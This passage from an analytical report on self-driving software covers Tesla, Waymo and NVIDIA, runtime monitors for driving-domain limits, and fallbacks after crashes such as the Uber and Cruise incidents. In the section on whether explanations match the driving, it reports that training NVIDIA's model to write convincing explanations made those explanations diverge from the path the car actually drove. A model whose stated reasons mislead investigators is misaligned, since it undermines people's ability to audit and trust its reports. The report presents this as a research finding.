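The reasoning model left the road in four or five fewer of the 75 scenes, a meaningful improvement. The difference in close encounters is less than one scene, well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA left out close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km.

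The path error also makes both versions look better than they are. The model made six predictions for each recording, and NVIDIA counted only the one closest to what the human driver did, whereas a car on the road has to choose a path without knowing which will turn out best. In the simulation, other road users followed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test couldn't show whether the car's driving would confuse or provoke them. NVIDIA also had a test car drive through city traffic without intervention, but didn't report how far it went.

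These results support the claim that reasoning helps with rare scenes. But even the better version had an incident every half a kilometre in scenes chosen to be hard, so the results are far from showing that the model could drive without supervision. NVIDIA has since released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, its main component has 32 billion parameters, and it uses cameras covering all sides of the car.

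### Will more data be enough?

Much of the optimism about general driving skill rests on scaling, the pattern in which models keep improving as they get larger and train on more data. Waymo, which is sceptical of a single end-to-end model, also says it benefits from this pattern. In NVIDIA's tests, a model with 7 billion parameters had 11% less path error than one with 0.5 billion.

The results for data were more mixed. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 clips reduced the error by about 13%, but a further increase to 2 million reduced the error by less than 1%. NVIDIA kept the model small and the amount of training fixed, so a larger model might have gained more from the extra clips. Average path error is also a poor measure of rare events, because a model could learn to handle overturned lorries perfectly and the average would hardly change.

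Scaling doesn't remove the need to find rare examples either. If an event occurs once in 10 million miles, a fleet must drive about a billion miles to record it 100 times. This favours Tesla, which had supplied its supervised driving software to 1.3 million vehicles by June 2026. It also explains why Tesla works so hard to choose which recordings to keep.

### When the car makes a mistake

The most common objection to end-to-end systems is that engineers can't easily tell why a system made a mistake. In a conventional system, an engineer can inspect the list of detected objects to see whether the perception software failed to detect a pedestrian or the planner failed to respond to one. An end-to-end system uses a single network, which has no such list.

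Elluswamy replies that developers can train the same network to produce other outputs. Tesla's network can show objects, traffic lights and the shape of the surrounding space, and answer questions in ordinary language. If a car parks too close to another, engineers can check whether it misjudged the distance. These outputs help, but the steering may not have depended on them. A network could mark a pedestrian correctly on its display while the part that controls the brakes relied on something else.

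The objection also applies to conventional systems, though their defenders sometimes understate this. Aslam and colleagues point out that nobody can write a complete specification for how a learned perception system should recognise pedestrians from pixels. Engineers can find which stage failed when the software is divided into stages, but that stage may itself be a network they can't fully explain.

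Japan addressed end-to-end systems in an October 2026 proposal to the UN working group on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. It credits these systems with flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the systems reach decisions, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators may struggle to find the root cause. Japan suggests that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules if necessary.

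Reproducing a decision should be the easiest of these problems to solve. If a car keeps its camera data and a record of its exact software version, investigators can run the same input again. With a model like Alpamayo-R1, they would also need the random values it started the path from. Finding the cause is harder, but they could edit the recording, for example by removing a puddle or a parked van, and see whether the car's action changes. The UN rules could require companies to keep what investigators need for such tests without specifying how the software must work.

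Retraining a network to correct a mistake in one scene can change how it drives in others. Elluswamy argues that a sufficiently large model can learn from all the examples at once, and so avoid creating one fault while fixing another. Regulators would still have to decide how much testing each new version needs. The Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its data, training and changes, so that they don't have to reapprove every update.

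### Do the explanations match the driving?

A written reason makes a mistake easier to investigate only if it reflects what the car was doing. NVIDIA found that the two don't automatically match. In one case, the model wrote that the car should stop at a junction and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never continued.

NVIDIA measured how often the explanation and the path agreed after different kinds of training:

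| Training | Grade for explanation (out of 5) | Agreement with path | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m |
| Plus a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m |
| Plus a reward for agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m |
| Plus a reward for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, the explanations became more convincing, but the driving became slightly worse and matched them less often. An investigator or a jury could easily have trusted those explanations too much. Rewarding agreement between the explanations and the driving corrected most of this, but the final model's explanation still didn't match its path about one time in six.

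Agreement doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the action either. A model could write "slowing for the cyclist" when it was really slowing for the brake lights ahead. The check would count this as a match because it compares the described manoeuvre with the path. Developers could test the reason by removing the cyclist from the video. If the car still slows down, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

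### End-to-end robotaxis have limits too

Companies that argue for general skill still restrict their own robotaxis. In October 2025, Elluswamy said Tesla's Austin service operated below 40 mph. By June 2026, he said Tesla was carrying passengers without supervision in Austin, Houston and Dallas. The change seems to have been gradual, since in August 2026 Bonk still wrote only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

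Tesla also uses geofences. In October 2026 it extended its Houston area from a small zone in the north-west to a long corridor reaching downtown, with only 34 cars to cover it, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). The usable area was smaller than the map suggested. *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (2026) reports that Ethan McKanna, who runs a site that tracks the fleet, found that the app refused pickups at some places well inside the boundary and once quoted about 40 minutes for a two-block trip. McKanna said other companies' maps also include places they don't serve, but called Houston the worst case he had seen.

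People also remain involved. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the Tesla critic Motorhead (2026), counted five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports. The count does not cover interventions on trips without a crash. Wayve planned commercial robotaxi trials for 2026 and, from 2027, software for private cars that drivers will have to supervise.

| Company | Driving software | Detailed maps | Limits |
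|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxi | One end-to-end network | No | Geofenced areas; under 40 mph in Austin in October 2025 |
| Tesla private cars | End-to-end network | No | A driver must supervise |
| Wayve road trip | One end-to-end model | No | A person supervised throughout |
| Waymo robotaxi | Large learned models trained together, with a separate checking layer | Yes | Approved, mapped areas |

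When Tesla removes the driver, it also limits the domain in which the car operates. This is roughly what one would expect from the engineering argument for such limits, whatever kind of software the car uses.

### Waymo's large models

Waymo's software is also much closer to Tesla's than its reputation for maps and rules suggests. Waymo describes a "foundation model" with two components that process the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly. The other, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes that need more interpretation. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, this second component can prompt the car to turn around. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path.

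Waymo trains these parts together, so training also uses errors in the path to adjust the components that process the scene. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports Waymo executive Dragomir Anguelov's point that "end-to-end" describes a training method, which a system with separate parts can still use. Waymo's parts exchange learned information as well as lists of objects and lanes. The lists let engineers test perception separately and give the checking layer something to verify.

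Waymo tried a simpler design in its research model EMMA, which turned camera images directly into a driving path but was weak at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Wayve may partly agree, since its own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although the company has published little about what that sub-system does.

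A company can therefore use a learned planner and still limit where its cars drive. A more general planner may let the company expand that area faster, but it doesn't determine how much evidence the company should have before removing the driver.

### How fast to lift the limits

The companies disagree most about what counts as that evidence. Tesla's cars have driven billions of miles with a driver supervising. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit", because human supervisors may compensate for problems without noticing. If a driver brakes early, for instance, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped in time. Tesla can replay such moments in its simulator, but the answer is only as reliable as the simulation.

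Driverless miles avoid this problem, but Tesla has far fewer. It announced in September 2026 that it had passed one million, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Waymo had more than 200 million. A million miles without a particular kind of crash would show with 95% confidence that such crashes happen less than once in about 330,000 miles. With 200 million miles, the figure would be once in 67 million, although Waymo's software changed a good deal over that distance.

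Both companies have a commercial interest in their answers. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of testing. Tesla would benefit if regulators accepted its supervised miles and simulations as enough, because it could then turn its huge existing fleet into robotaxis.

A developer could support the claim that its model is general by publishing how often supervisors take over in a new city's first weeks, compared with cities that were already in the training data. If takeover rates were the same across dozens of cities with similar roads and weather, regulators would have good reason to approve later cities faster. They would still need data from driverless miles to measure the rare crashes that supervisors would have prevented.

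## Can a vehicle tell when it has met something outside its limits?

A domain limit protects people only while the car stays inside the domain, so the car has to detect when conditions change. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, doubt that cars can do this reliably. Developers write an operational design domain (ODD) from the conditions they have foreseen. A car also encounters things that nobody listed, often well inside the ODD, and its software may be wrong about them with high confidence.

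In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argues that fixing each surprise as it turns up may not help much if there are very many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and each occurs once in a million miles, so that a car meets a surprise every 1,000 miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles will see almost all of them, and engineers can fix them. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a car still meets a surprise every 1,000 miles, but the same fleet will see only about 10% of the kinds. After engineers fix those, a car will still meet an unfixed surprise about every 1,100 miles.

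In 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's driverless total, a fleet would encounter about 86% of the rarer kinds of surprise. Koopman's argument is therefore weaker for a large operator than for a small one, provided that someone notices each surprise and the fix works.

Cummings (2023) argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a neural network's probability estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. Software can be confidently wrong, as when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023. The robotaxi had detected the bus, but its software was predicting the bus's movement from the front section, which the rear section had hidden from view. Buses were an ordinary part of Cruise's ODD, so checking the ODD would not have raised an alarm.

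An unlisted hazard inside a car's operational design domain (ODD) doesn't trigger a fallback, so the car has to cope with it. Developers can fairly say that an ODD isn't meant to list every object a car might meet, and that a safety case allows for some risk from unknown scenarios.

### What the car has to notice

Fog is the easiest case because engineers know what the car should measure. If the ODD excludes visibility below a certain distance, the car can estimate visibility from its sensors and compare it with the limit, though the estimate may be inaccurate.

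A closed freeway lane is harder to recognise. It is outside the space where the car may drive, but no instrument measures whether a lane is closed, so the car has to infer it from cones, signs, arrow boards and parked lorries. Under US guidance, the distance in feet between cones beside a closed lane can be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph that is 130 feet, or about 40 metres, so a car can drive between two cones without touching either.

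An unforeseen event inside the domain is even harder to detect, because the road, weather and speed are all within limits. The car can only detect that the scene is unfamiliar or that its predictions are failing.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system (ADS) killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs what the software did:

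| Seconds before impact | Software's response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Detects her by lidar and classifies her as a stationary "other" object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", finds that it can't steer around her, and starts a one-second delay |
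| 0.2 | Ends the delay, begins to slow down and sounds an alert |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and travelling at nearly 45 mph, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 28 metres. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

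Uber's software also wasn't designed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing, so it wouldn't have predicted her path properly even if it had classified her correctly. People cross roads between junctions every day, so this event was unforeseen only in the sense that the design left it out.

Uber had added the one-second delay because the software raised so many false alarms about collisions. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the operator was looking at her phone. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented the collision, but it could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph if the brakes had worked instantly.

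The board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The changing classifications are the most relevant evidence on whether a vehicle can detect its limits. When a tracked object switches between three categories in three seconds, that is a clear sign that the software can't identify it, but Uber's system didn't slow the car in response.

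### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo designs its cars to stop for school buses, and also not to obstruct priority vehicles, a category that includes school buses. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that software it deployed in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had seen a school bus and stopped, or were stopping, then calculated that they might be in its way and drove on to clear the road. Both rules are sensible, but they conflicted here, and the software wrongly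 put clearing the road ahead of stopping for the bus.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past the stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced a recall in early December, but believed the fix was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

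The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before or just after the Waymo sent its question and one behind the Waymo, and no one was hit.

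In that case the car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent a query, as a cautious designer would want. It then abandoned a correct decision because the answer it received was wrong.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and the later incidents may have had other causes, as the wrong answer in January did.

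The number of incidents is unclear. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools documented six. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes NHTSA's filing, reports that the agency's summary lists eight citations from Austin and marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. A district can record a violation that never leads to a citation, which may explain some of the difference.

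Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. If that account is complete, the later changes probably helped. But schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones came in two rounds, with a recall in between.

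| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cases of cars in closed lanes |
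| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo's pause on freeway driving in all its markets becomes public |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

The spring events had at least two causes, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones, either because they failed to recognise the work zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car that did the latter may have had good evidence that the lane was closed and entered it anyway.

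Shortly before the May pause became public, a Bay Area rider posted a video of a Waymo behaving strangely in a work zone. Waymo cited no particular incident at the time and said it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" (SFist, 2026).

The June remedy addressed both causes. New software recognized work zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made better use of information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away without their needing to recognize the zones from the road.

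The software still didn't solve the problem. Three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame in the second week of November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. These are presumably the three cases dated 9 November in Waymo's recall documents, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes. A day later, another Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing all lanes with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

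### California redraws the boundary

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into zones where people and equipment were at work, even after the earlier restrictions and fixes. The order stopping this driving covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

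The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had been driving on them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It was the second such halt of the year.

The restriction shows how a domain limit can compensate for poor detection. A car can't always tell whether workers have closed a lane, but it can reliably check on a map whether a road is a freeway. The regulator therefore replaced the limit the car kept missing with one that excludes all freeways. This also rules out the great majority of freeway trips, on which no lane is closed.

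One of the two November recalls covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other covers manual traffic direction by police officers and emergency workers. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer for a time. Waymo had completed a software update by 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

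If an officer tells a human driver to wait and a lorry then passes between them, the driver will normally keep waiting. The car needs the same kind of memory. The software in Herzberg's case had a similar weakness, because it discarded its earlier observations of her.

### Which vehicles the numbers count

The figures in these filings look inconsistent, but most of them count different things.

| Filing | Vehicles | Population |
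|---|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate for Waymo's fifth-generation system |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless operation |
| Work-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles under review |
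| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each | Fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles |

The two November recalls cover the same cars, so they don't add up to 9,000. The June recall covers software dating back to March 2022 and probably includes some cars that were no longer carrying passengers, which would explain why it exceeds the fleet of about 3,000 that Waymo reported earlier in the year. It is harder to explain why the 2,895 figure is 172 below the total for the recall under review, but Waymo may have retired some of those cars.

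### Waymo's defence

Waymo attributes the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances and says none led to a collision or an injury. It also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. The comparison with human drivers also matters for school buses. In Austin, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in January were not Waymos, and the company's safety board considered how often people make the same mistake before deciding on the December recall.

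None of the 11 entries ended in a collision, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. If each had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none. The entries also weren't independent, since three came from the same day and place. A fault shared by every car in the fleet can recur within minutes, unlike an inattentive driver's mistake, which doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

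Several of these failures happened after the car had detected something relevant. The school-bus software had identified the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* covers Waymo cars that could detect a possibly flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Both problems involved how the software weighted what the car had detected, so better sensors would not have fixed them.

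### Checking the listed conditions

The simplest runtime monitor for an ODD compares each listed condition with its limit. For fog, engineers can work out the limit from the stopping distance. A car travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 99 metres to stop. If visibility drops to 60 metres, the car can't stop within the distance it can see. Slowing to 20 m/s would cut the stopping distance to 50 metres, which may keep the car within its limits.

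Spray from a lorry can cut visibility for a second, so the monitor usually needs several consecutive bad readings before it acts. A three-second wait prevents many false alarms, but a car at 29 m/s travels 87 metres in that time. Shortening the wait usually causes more false alarms.

To detect a condition like a lane closure, the monitor has to combine clues. Suppose that one stretch of freeway in 1,000 has a closed lane, and that a certain pattern of cones is 100 times as likely beside a closed lane as an open one. If the car detects the pattern, the chance of a closure is about 9%. If it then detects an arrow board, which is also 100 times as likely beside a closed lane, the chance rises to about 91%.

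A 9% chance of driving at speed among people on foot is a good reason to slow down, but a monitor that acted only when a closure was more likely than not would ignore the cones. The June update, which made Waymo's cars slow down when they might be in a work zone, follows this logic. The calculation is also valid only if the clues are independent, and a camera problem could make the car miss both the cones and the board.

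None of this helps with a condition that nobody put on the list.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

To catch unlisted conditions, researchers try to detect inputs that differ from the training data, which they call out-of-distribution detection. The most obvious approach is to use the classifier's own confidence. A typical classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

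probability of a category = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all categories

If an object scores 8 for "vehicle", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "other", the softmax formula gives "vehicle" a probability of 99.7%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even when the object belongs to none of the categories, so a strange object can still get a confident label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) reports that a network trained to read handwritten digits classified random noise as a digit with an average confidence of 91%.

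They also found that unfamiliar images tend to get somewhat lower confidence than familiar ones, so confidence is still useful as a warning. Other methods try to improve on it. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when they disagree. A distance method checks how far the network's internal description of an image lies from those of the training images. For example, if a feature averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away, which suggests that the image contains something new.

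Chan, Lis, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2021) tested such methods on road scenes in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. The main test has 100 photographs containing objects that driving datasets normally leave out, such as animals and unusual vehicles. Each method scores every pixel for unfamiliarity. The researchers set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the pixels in unfamiliar objects, then measured how many ordinary pixels the method flagged by mistake.

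| Method | Ordinary pixels flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
| Low confidence in the chosen category | 72% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91% |
| Distance from the training data | 87% |
| Training the network to be unsure about unrelated objects | 15% |

The first three were close to useless at that threshold. The fourth did much better because its developers had trained the network to assign low confidence to objects from a general image collection. Later methods have improved on this considerably. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023), in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, cut the error to about 4% by scoring whole regions of the image instead of separate pixels.

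Pixel errors don't translate directly into false alarms, since a monitor can ignore isolated specks. The test's more basic limitation is that it measures whether a system notices strange-looking objects, and traffic cones and school buses don't look strange. A detector could score perfectly and still miss a closed lane, where familiar objects are arranged in a way that changes what the car may do.

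Other researchers try to predict when the driving itself will go wrong. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor from a network trained to compress and rebuild images from normal driving. The network rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a rising error is a warning. In a simulator, they added rain, snow, fog and darkness that the driving software had not trained on. The monitor predicted 77% of the resulting failures, up to six seconds in advance.

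Six seconds is long enough for most cars to stop, but the monitor missed nearly a quarter of the failures. The test probably favoured it, because fog and darkness alter the whole image, while three distant cones alter very little of it. Newer systems may be better at interpreting an arrangement of cones. Waymo's, for example, uses a component trained from Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, but Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes in November 2026.

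### How false alarms limit a monitor

Dangerous surprises are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous surprises and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes. If one scene in 10,000 contains a dangerous surprise, a million scenes will produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 will be real.

A robotaxi driving ten hours a day would have about 360 false alarms daily. A fleet of 3,000 would have more than a million a day, or about 15,000 for each of Waymo's roughly 70 remote agents on duty. The false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of thousands before a car could ask a person about every alarm.

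Uber faced the same pressure in 2018 and responded by having its system wait a second before acting. Developers now have better options. A monitor can raise an alarm only when two different methods agree, or only when the unfamiliar object is near the planned path. It can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that a weak warning makes the car slow by a few miles per hour and only a strong one starts a fallback. Slowing slightly 360 times a day would annoy passengers and the drivers behind, but stopping that often, sometimes in a freeway lane, would be much more dangerous than most of the surprises the monitor was built to catch.

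## Is stopping, or asking a person, a safe way out?

A car that detects a problem needs a safe way to end the trip or get past the difficulty. Defenders of limited systems tend to consider this easy, because a stationary car can't run anyone over and a person can answer questions that the software can't. On this view, a domain limit doesn't have to cover everything that can happen on a road, because the car can stop or call for help when it meets something the limit doesn't cover.

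Physics supports part of this argument. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing from 50 km/h to 10 km/h removes 96% of it. But the argument also depends on the car being able to reach a suitable stopping place and on somebody being free to help.

### The steps of a fallback

A British paper on the new UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the triggers for a fallback: collisions, faults, remote commands to stop, leaving the operational design domain (ODD), and a person in the car failing to take over. These can leave the car in very different states. When snow starts to settle, everything on the car may still work, and it may have several minutes to find a parking space. After a crash, some sensors may be broken and someone may be lying beside the car.

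The car's options for where to stop depend on what still works. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) points out that a car that has to keep driving after a fault may need different backup hardware from one that only has to stop. The paper's method rates each of the car's remaining abilities by the weakest part it depends on, so good cameras don't make up for a failed computer. It also checks the sensors in each direction separately, because a car that has lost its right-hand sensors may still detect most of the road but be unable to pull over safely to the right.

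In the next stage, the manoeuvre, the car signals, slows down, changes lanes if necessary and stops. The UN rules specify when a car has to do this, but not how (GlobalAutoRegs). Afterwards, the car has to warn other drivers, report its position to the operator, and wait until someone collects it or clears it to continue. The wait can easily be the longest stage, since pulling over might take 20 seconds and a tow truck might take 20 minutes to arrive.

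### Lane, shoulder or exit

The simplest option is to stop in the current lane, because the car may need only its brakes. On a city street, this is often good enough. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². That driver needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph on a city street, but about 104 metres from 65 mph on a freeway. If a lorry hides the stopped car until there are only 60 metres left, the driver on the city street can stop in time, but the driver on the freeway hits the car at about 55 mph.

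| Stopping place | What the car must be able to do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| In lane, city street | Brake | It blocks traffic, including fire engines |
| In lane, freeway | Brake | Other vehicles approach at high speed |
| Freeway shoulder | Change lanes and find a clear stretch | A crash on the way, or a vehicle drifting onto the shoulder |
| Next exit or car park | Keep driving, perhaps for several kilometres | The fault gets worse before it arrives |

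A safer stopping place usually requires a harder manoeuvre, so the car has to weigh one against the other:

total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + (risk per minute stopped × minutes stopped)

Suppose a car on a freeway will have to wait 20 minutes for a tow truck. Stopping in its lane might carry a crash risk of 1 in 100,000 during the manoeuvre and 1 in 10,000 for each minute afterwards, or about 20 in 10,000 in total. Moving to the shoulder might carry a risk of 2 in 10,000 during the lane changes and 1 in 200,000 for each minute afterwards, or about 3 in 10,000 in total, so the shoulder is clearly better. But if a failed side sensor raises the risk of the lane changes to 1 in 100, the car should stop in its lane.

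These numbers are invented, but they show why neither "always stop at once" nor "always clear the lane" is a good rule. The car also has to determine what state it is in, which is hardest just after a collision.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved towards the roadside, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

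Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking now would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
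| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Cruise's software chose its response based on the type of collision. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the software classified this collision as a side impact, which called for a less drastic response, so the car headed for the outermost lane.

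The software estimated where the impact had occurred from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. By then the pedestrian was so close to the car that the lidar could detect little except a raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the system caused harm while working as built.

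One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them. The car stopped only because it detected wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues the car should have waited for remote staff to check before it moved. The staff connected within five seconds, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging. He suggests criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. His later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), also points to the lack of a safety driver in the car.

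A remote connection alone wasn't enough, however. One assistant saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor, and no message to the team clearly described the dragging until 3:45 the next morning.

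The draft UN rules dealt with this problem by requiring a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objects that the rule seems to assume an agent will be nearby, although response times vary widely across the United States. The objection is strongest on freeways, where a car might have to sit in a fast lane for a long time. Letting a remote assistant release the car would shorten the wait, but only if the assistant could confirm that nobody was underneath, and Cruise's sensors had blind spots close to the car and below it.

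### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. At its peak it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up.

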